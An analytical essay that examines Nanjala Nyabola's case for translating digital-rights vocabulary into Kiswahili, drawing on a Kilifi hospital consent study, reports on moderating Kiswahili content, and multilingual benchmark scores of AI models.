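Nigeria has started translating its data protection Act. TechAfrica News (2025) reported that the regulator had worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook, to translate it into Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Ojo (2025), in *NDPC unveils Yoruba version of NDPC Act in partnership with Meta*, reported that only the Yoruba version was ready. Ojo's account is probably more accurate, since it cites the head of the regulator as saying that the other two would follow. The partnership is a little awkward because the Act covers Meta's own use of data, but the project shows that a whole statute can be translated into an African language.

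Kenya could address language earlier in its next major technology law. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest, The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), the bill would create an AI commissioner and require the commissioner to run AI literacy programmes nationwide through schools, technology hubs and counties. Companies would have to disclose what an AI system is for, how much of the process it automates and what they have done about bias. The digest is in English, and its account of these duties does not specify a language for the programmes or disclosures. A company could therefore meet every disclosure requirement with a document that the person concerned cannot read. Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026) lists the bill at second reading, so senators could still add a language requirement.

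### What patients in Kilifi understood

A study at a hospital on the Kenyan coast provides better evidence on whether Kiswahili words help. In *Patients’ understanding of telemedicine terms required for informed consent*, Odhiambo and Mars (2018) examined whether patients could understand a request for consent to telemedicine, meaning medical care by phone or computer. They asked a Kiswahili linguist, a Kiswahili teacher, a medical officer and an IT specialist to translate 40 terms. The team could not translate 14, including "encryption", "firewall" and "telemedicine".

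A data collector then interviewed 92 patients and companions at Kilifi County Hospital. The first 50 said whether they understood each Kiswahili term and, if so, explained it. The other 42 did the same in both languages. The table shows how many of those 42 understood some of the terms.

| Term | Understood in Kiswahili | Understood in English |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | 83% | 26% |
| Confidentiality | 67% | 31% |
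| Trusted third party | 62% | 12% |
| Authentication | 60% | 10% |
| Email | 43% | 43% |
| Computer | 57% | 90% |
| Internet | 0% | 69% |

Kiswahili helped a great deal with "consent" and "confidentiality", which concern how people treat one another and would be familiar to patients from ordinary life. It did not help with the names of technologies, which people had often met only in English, if at all. None of the 42 could explain "encryption", one of the terms left in English. The lexicon later supplied a Kiswahili term, *usimbaji fiche*, but there is little reason to think that the term alone would have helped much.

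The interviews also show that asking people whether they understand a term is not enough. Of the 92 participants, 35 said they understood the Kiswahili for "antivirus", but none of them could explain it. The result for "autonomy" is also doubtful, because the translators used *uhuru*, which most people took to mean freedom in general. That is correct Kiswahili but not what a doctor means by a patient's autonomy.

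*Ngugi and Mazrui in Digitalization Policy* wrongly says that the patients could not give informed consent to the study. Every participant gave written consent to it. Odhiambo and Mars doubted whether patients could give valid consent to a telemedicine consultation. The paper also presents the research as evidence of what happens when nobody translates technical terms, but Odhiambo and Mars had translated 26 of the terms. Fewer than half of the participants understood more than half of those, so the patients' difficulties did not come only from a lack of translation.

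The results support Nyabola's argument where rights rest on familiar ideas, which most of these patients would not have understood in English alone. They limit it for unfamiliar technology, which the patients needed explained in any language, and for which Odhiambo and Mars suggest comic strips. The lexicon contains both sorts of term. *Faragha data*, "data privacy", builds on a word for seclusion and might be understood about as well as "confidentiality" was. *Alogaridhimu*, "algorithm", seems more likely to need an explanation, as "antivirus" did.

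The hospital is in an area where Kiswahili is the most common language, about two-thirds of the participants had no more than primary schooling, and 92% did not use computers, so the results do not represent Kenya as a whole. But these are the people Nyabola worries about most, and the research is still much stronger evidence than anyone's impression of a public meeting.

### Mobile money in two languages

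Nyabola's example of successful translation is mobile money. Kenya's phone companies let customers choose English or Kiswahili for the menus on their SIM cards, and by her figures mobile money transactions in 2017 equalled 33% of the country's GDP.

Kiswahili menus probably helped, but mobile money had other advantages. It worked on a basic phone, so customers needed neither a computer nor a bank account, and it let them send small sums to anyone with a phone. Local agents took in and paid out cash. A tax website has no comparable advantages in any language. Nyabola gives no data on how many customers chose Kiswahili, or on whether they made fewer mistakes or used more services as a result, which would help isolate the effect of the menus.

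Even if the menus explained much of the success, they would show only that Kiswahili helps people use a service. A customer can send money through a Kiswahili menu for years without learning that she has a right to object when a shop keeps her number. Nyabola makes a similar point in The Nation, writing that translating financial terms while leaving digital rights in English treats African communities as valuable only as markets. The example illustrates that complaint better than it proves what translation can achieve.

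### Objections to Kiswahili

Some critics doubt that Kiswahili is a good language for decolonisation. Coastal traders, including slave traders, carried it inland. Missionaries used it to win converts, and German colonial officials made it the common language of their territory, with primary schooling in Kiswahili and secondary schooling in German.

Europeans also shaped standard Swahili. In a discussion published by Magallanes Blanco and colleagues, Kathleen Siminyu, then a machine learning fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, said that rival missionary groups had each argued for the dialect spoken where they worked. Kiunguja, the dialect of Zanzibar, became the standard, and nobody consulted the Swahili people about the choice or the extra vocabulary the new standard needed. Teachers now correct native speakers for talking as they do at home, and some of the other dialects are close to extinction.

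Nyabola accepts much of this. In a later article, *Citizenship, language and digital rights* (2024), she writes that Kiswahili has its own history of domination, and she does not present it as the only African language that could serve this purpose. This weakens the idea that replacing English with Kiswahili is decolonising in itself, but it does not affect her claim about access. A Kiswahili explanation will reach people whom an English one misses, however they came to speak the language, though Kenyans who know little Kiswahili would need something else.

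Other writers reply that Africans have made European languages their own. The Nigerian novelist Chinua Achebe argued that because colonial powers had created Africa's nations, European languages gave those nations a chance to develop national literatures. The linguist Sinfree Makoni and colleagues add that language policies tend to ignore the non-standard forms of European languages that Africans speak. Nyabola answers that none of this changes the violence with which colonisers imposed those languages. She is right about the history, but Achebe was concerned with what Africans could do with English now. Her argument about access is a better answer, because a Kenyan who knows no English cannot use Kenyan English either. The objection does suggest that the government could, at little cost, explain "data controller" in the English that Kenyans actually speak. This would help people who know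 some English but not legal English.

Some people also asked the project why it had not used Sheng. In the 2021 draft, Nyabola partly agrees, suggesting that Sheng might be a more organic choice for Kenya's digital citizens, who are mostly young. But Sheng has no standard form, and its words can mark the speaker's generation, so a printed list would soon look dated and would leave out many older and rural people. Writers who want young readers will probably keep mixing languages, as the ODPC did in 2024 and KELIN did in 2026, and a lexicon can give them more Kiswahili words to use. That would suit Nyabola, who writes in The Nation that she wants Africans to be able to switch languages when they discuss digital rights, as they already do on social media.

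### Tanzania

Tanzania fits the argument poorly because it had more of the Kiswahili vocabulary than Kenya but less law on digital rights. Nyabola notes that the Kiswahili text of Tanzania's constitution does not name privacy as a right, only a general right to keep things secret. The government also restricted social media during the 2020 election, which Nyabola describes as an attempt to frustrate the opposition's organising.

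Tanzania's parliament passed a Personal Data Protection Act in late 2022, and it took effect in May 2023. *Ngugi and Mazrui in Digitalization Policy*, published in 2024, was therefore out of date in stating that Tanzania has no data protection law. The Act's Kiswahili title, *Sheria ya Ulinzi wa Taarifa Binafsi*, uses *taarifa binafsi*, "private information", where the lexicon borrows the word *data*. Even with the Act and the vocabulary in place, the government cut off the internet across the country during the general election of October 2025.

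Having the vocabulary for digital rights is therefore not enough to secure them, and Kenya's Huduma Namba case showed that it is not strictly necessary either. The two countries also differ in their courts, party politics and freedom to protest, any of which could matter more than vocabulary.

Vocabulary may still help, more with some harms than with others. People in Tanzania could tell that the internet had stopped working without knowing a technical term for it. But if a shop sells a person's phone number, or a biased program marks down her loan application, she may not suspect anything until someone explains that this can happen. The Kilifi results suggest that she is more likely to follow the explanation if it uses Kiswahili for ideas such as consent and keeps the English names of technologies she already knows.

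## What the argument implies for content moderation and AI systems

Content moderation is the process by which people and software decide which posts a platform removes, limits or leaves up. Nyabola applied her argument about language to moderation in her essay for The Nation, written while work on the lexicon was under way. She thought platforms would need to moderate posts in at least the eight indigenous African languages with more than ten million speakers, and that even this would cover only a handful of the continent's 54 countries. They would also need to cover the African Union's five non-indigenous official languages, and unofficial ones such as Sheng and pidgin. Otherwise, she wrote, a post in Oromo or Tigrinya, two languages of the Horn of Africa, that incites ethnic violence will go viral before an English-speaking moderator in the Philippines or the United States realises what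 it means.

The number of speakers is only a rough guide to where moderators are most needed. Tigrinya, one of Nyabola's own examples, has around ten million speakers, so it could fall on either side of her threshold. Her other example is the Kinyarwanda word for "cockroach", which can be a mild insult or an incitement to genocide because of how people in Rwanda used it before the killings there. A moderator who translates the word correctly but doesn't know that history may leave up a post that incites violence.

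A professor in Tanzania whom Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed for *Think Outside the Data* recalled that people spread hatred around the 2007–08 Kenyan election with *madoadoa*, an ordinary word for spots. By the 2022 election, they had switched to phrases from a popular song about not taking orders. A list of dangerous words from the first election would have been of little use in the second.

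In her 2021 draft, Nyabola adds that Africans often change languages online to control who understands them. Some switch to a language that software can't translate to criticise powerful people, and others do it to get hate speech past automated moderation. Better language software would expose both groups. Nyabola wants platforms to understand African languages, but a government could use the same software to look for its critics. The risk is real in Kenya, because officials there tried to ban "guard the vote".

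### How platforms moderate Kiswahili

Kiswahili is a useful test of Nyabola's claims because it is one of the few African languages that platforms already pay people to moderate. *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024), a report for the Washington nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, examines how well this moderation works. Elswah interviewed 23 people, including 14 current or former moderators who had worked for contractors in Kenya. She also surveyed 143 frequent social media users, about two-thirds of them in Kenya and the rest in Tanzania, and held a discussion with ten language researchers from Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania.

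Elswah found three approaches to moderating Kiswahili content. In one, Meta applied the same policies to all Kiswahili users, and its Kiswahili moderators also had to review English posts from around the world. One recalled handling cases from Norway. The contractor had hired these moderators for a scarce skill, but they spent some of their time on posts that many others could have read.

TikTok gave its moderators only English and Kiswahili posts from East Africa, and it adjusted some rules by country. For example, moderators had to tag khat, a leaf chewed as a stimulant, as a drug in videos from Tanzania but not in videos from Kenya, where it is a legal cash crop. But the contractors in Nairobi hired almost only Kenyans, and Kiswahili differs between the two countries. *Shoga* can mean "friend" in Tanzania but is more likely to mean "gay" in Kenya, so a Kenyan moderator could mistake a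 friendly greeting for an insult.

Moderators had little time to check. One told Elswah about a target of a thousand cases a day, or less than half a minute each in an eight-hour shift. A former moderator described guessing at Tanzanian posts, or asking a quality analyst who was also Kenyan, and losing marks for wrong guesses.

JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, uses moderators from each country to review that country's posts. It automatically removes spam, insults and posts that many users have reported, but a person makes the final decision on the reported posts. A member of its team said the moderators' local knowledge also helps it refuse officials' demands to take content down. Digital rights activists praised the results. However, the platform has about three million users a day, and Elswah questions whether much larger platforms could afford the same approach.

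These findings support Nyabola's view that platforms neglect African users, but they suggest that counting supported languages understates the problem. Kiswahili would be on any minimum list of languages to support, yet moderators who spoke it did not always understand posts from a neighbouring country.

The evidence shows how mistakes happen more clearly than how often they happen. Elswah has no error rates for the three approaches, so the case for JamiiForums rests mostly on its reputation. In the survey, about 46% of those who had reported a post said the platform took action, but there is no comparable figure for English posts. A Tanzanian content creator told Elswah that Facebook had ignored her reports of an account impersonating a relative because the account was in Swahili. When she emailed a contact at Meta a month later, the account came down in under two hours. Recognising an impersonator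 doesn't take much Kiswahili, so the main obstacle may have been getting anyone to review her reports.

Some moderators hired by contractors had expected to be content "creators". Elswah blames the contractors, who avoided describing the work or its graphic material in advertisements and interviews. Nyabola might add that an English job title made the concealment easier, but a Kiswahili title would not have helped applicants much if interviewers still refused to explain the job.

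### Why more data may not be enough

Engineers usually attribute poor moderation software to Kiswahili being a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text or speech for building language software. The researchers in Elswah's discussion agreed that they needed more data, especially in Sheng, which picks up words from songs, memes and political events and varies between neighbourhoods. They struggled to find people who knew current Sheng well enough to label examples. Some researchers used ChatGPT instead, which risks carrying its errors into the new software.

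Nyabola's 2021 draft gives a different technical reason, which is that computers process language by rules and Sheng defies rules. Her description of computers was already out of date, since most modern language software learns from examples. Her conclusion still holds in another form, because the examples of Sheng that software learns from also become dated.

Shahid and colleagues argue that companies are partly responsible for the shortage of data. They interviewed 22 AI researchers and practitioners who worked on Swahili, Tamil, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua, including six Swahili specialists. Academics said platforms had cut off access to the posts they needed to study. X, Reddit and Meta had restricted access, and TikTok offered its research tool only to people in the United States and Europe. A researcher in Nairobi could therefore know which phrases to look for but have no lawful way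 to collect posts that contain them.

The tools for filling the gap were also flawed. Software that identifies languages often labelled mixed posts as English. Kenyan researchers found that Google Translate favoured old-fashioned Sheng over newer varieties, while Tanzanians complained that it favoured Kenyan Sheng over their standard Kiswahili. Google's Perspective, which scores how offensive comments are, scored them by American standards. A Kenyan student said that it missed the disrespect in calling someone "dawg", which Americans use for a friend.

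Shahid and colleagues also blame the way language models divide up text. Models process words in fragments, which software usually chooses by how often letters occur together in the training text. This suits English, which dominates that text and whose words have few endings. Kiswahili puts more meaning into a single word. *Tupatane*, "let's meet each other", contains parts meaning "we", "meet" and "each other", and these are harder for a model to learn if the software cuts the word in the wrong places. Dividing words correctly is harder still when protesters add English without a space, as in the hashtag #TupataneTuesday.

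Shahid and colleagues reached an explanation close to Nyabola's through their interviews. They use the idea of coloniality to connect today's shortage of data to the colonial suppression of languages, and they think companies neglect places that bring in little money. A practitioner who had worked at Meta said that its safety team put the United States first because most revenue came from Western markets. The interview study supports Nyabola's claim that markets will not serve African languages well, but it isn't entirely independent of the moderation study because Elswah worked on both.

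### How well AI models handle African languages

*The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues, 2025) found documented support for 42 of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages in the models it reviewed. Only Swahili, Amharic, Afrikaans and Malagasy had support in all the older multilingual models it compared.

The count reflects what developers documented more than what models can do. Developers of the large commercial models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, had not clearly stated which languages they covered, so the 42 come mainly from smaller and older models. Support for a language also doesn't guarantee quality. Shahid's interviewees found that models including mBERT and XLM-R, both of which support Swahili, were poor at detecting harmful posts in the languages they studied.

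Test scores are more informative. OpenAI gave results for a translated set of school science questions in its system card for GPT-4o, a model it released in 2024. A system card is a developer's report on a model's test results and risks. The table shows the percentage that three OpenAI models answered correctly.

| Model | English | Swahili | Amharic | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.3 | 62.1 | 6.1 | 27.3 |
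| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 83.5 | 27.4 | 31.7 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 86.5 | 71.4 | 65.8 |

Most of the questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. GPT-4 did little better than that in Amharic, although Hussen and colleagues found that Amharic was the best-represented African language in the models they counted. GPT-4 did far better in Swahili. GPT-4o scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 in Amharic and Yoruba.

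The improvement weakens one of Shahid and colleagues' claims. OpenAI's models still choose word fragments by frequency, which may be a handicap for African languages but did not prevent rapid progress. The companies' interest in building models that work everywhere seems to have helped more than linguists' advice about grammar.

Anthropic's models followed a similar pattern. An older edition of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* compares five Claude models on professionally translated exam questions. The models scored 64.7% to 89.5% as well in Swahili as in English, and 46.1% to 78.9% as well in Yoruba. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that by September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% across 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa.

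An average across so many languages can hide low scores in a few. If four languages scored ten points below the rest, the average would fall by less than one point. Still, the trend suggests that the best models now have little trouble with exam questions in standard Kiswahili, and that languages with less support have been catching up.

Exam questions are a poor guide to moderation, though, because they use careful, standard language and have one right answer. A post might mix Sheng, English and a reference to last week's song, and people from different regions may disagree about whether it is offensive. Hussen and colleagues also identify invented facts and weaker safety behaviour as problems for large models in low-resource languages, mainly because good data is scarce.

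Shahid and colleagues suggest that regulators should make platforms publish, for each language, their software's recall (the share of harmful posts it catches) and precision (the share of flagged posts that are harmful). Accuracy alone can mislead, because if one post in a hundred is harmful, software that flags nothing will be right 99% of the time. Low recall would reveal the unchecked incitement that Nyabola describes, and low precision the wrongful removal of jokes, greetings and political criticism.

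The dialect problem also affects speech software. Mozilla's Common Voice is a public collection of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud, which developers can use to build such software. Kathleen Siminyu, who has criticised the way missionaries chose the standard dialect, worked on its Kiswahili recordings. If the sentences are in standard Kiswahili, a volunteer from Mombasa will contribute her accent but not the words she would use at home. Software built from such recordings could recognise her speech best when she uses the standard Kiswahili she was taught at school.

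### The machine translation objection

Nyabola's 2021 draft and her essay for The Nation do not discuss chatbots, whose progress raises an obvious objection to her project. Anyone with a smartphone can now ask a chatbot to translate Kenya's Data Protection Act into Kiswahili. They can also ask what a "data processor" is, and ask again if the answer makes no sense. Being able to ask questions may be more valuable than the translation. The patients in Kilifi needed someone to explain unfamiliar technology to them, and they could not ask a printed lexicon a follow-up question.

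One reply is that translation needs agreed terms. Kiswahili has at least three terms for artificial intelligence, including the lexicon's *akili unde*, so two people who ask a chatbot separately may get different ones. That is awkward if they want to sign the same petition or argue about the same clause on the radio, though it hardly matters to someone reading alone.

The reply is a good argument for a standard vocabulary, but not necessarily for the lexicon's. Models tend to repeat the most common words in their training text, so the practitioners' reports that used *ufuatiliaji* for surveillance may influence them more than a set of playing cards. A regulator or campaign group could avoid this by giving a chatbot the lexicon and telling it to use those terms. The lexicon's bilingual definitions would suit this use well.

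AI translations may also contain errors, but so do human ones, such as the mistake about withdrawn consent in CIPIT's guide. A good model might well have made fewer mistakes, but a person in a dispute with a company would still want a text that a court accepts.

Nyabola's own reply is about power. In The Nation she writes that African activists were already building better translation software, but that "even this is not enough". People who take part only through translation enter a digital world "shaped by the paranoias and predilections" of places they may never visit. Software that handles Kiswahili therefore does not by itself create a public that can contest technology in Kiswahili. A platform could use a model that interprets every Kiswahili post perfectly and still apply a rule that no East African had any say in, with no useful way to appeal.

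The distinction is sound, but a shared vocabulary is not enough to contest technology. It helps people argue with one another, but they still need a court, regulator or union that can make a company listen. Kenya's content moderators have done more than most to challenge the platforms. According to Elswah, they formed a union with more than 150 members, and moderators who had lost their jobs sued Meta and its contractor Sama. They were unusually well placed to do so because companies had come to Kenya partly for its English speakers. Their case shows what organised people can achieve, and it fits Nyabola's complaint that people challenge technology companies in English.

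### Nyabola's doubts about AI

Nyabola's more recent criticism of AI is less about language. In August 2025 Wale Lawal, the editor of the Nigerian magazine The Republic (2025), interviewed her for *Who Do We Imagine AI Is Built By and Built For?* By then she had spent three years developing an African feminist philosophy for regulating digital technology.

Nyabola objected to people talking about technology in Africa as if it acted by itself, without African people making decisions. She was also sceptical of "leapfrogging", the idea that poor countries can skip stages of development by adopting the latest technology, and called it a "magic wand". In the article, Lawal summarises her work by asking whether AI is the future Africa needs, but the wording is Lawal's and is not enough to conclude that Nyabola rejects AI altogether.

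Nyabola's main example was water. She said that someone who had to walk 35 kilometres for two litres of drinking water would, if asked to design an AI system, think about water from the start rather than after the technology became popular. She gave no figures for how much water AI uses, and the effect on any village would depend on where companies put their data centres. The example still illustrates her point about whose needs designers consider first.

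The argument also implies that better language coverage has limits. If a company trained a model to speak flawless Kiswahili, the women in Nyabola's example could ask it why the new data centre was using their water, but they would still have had no part in deciding where to build the centre.
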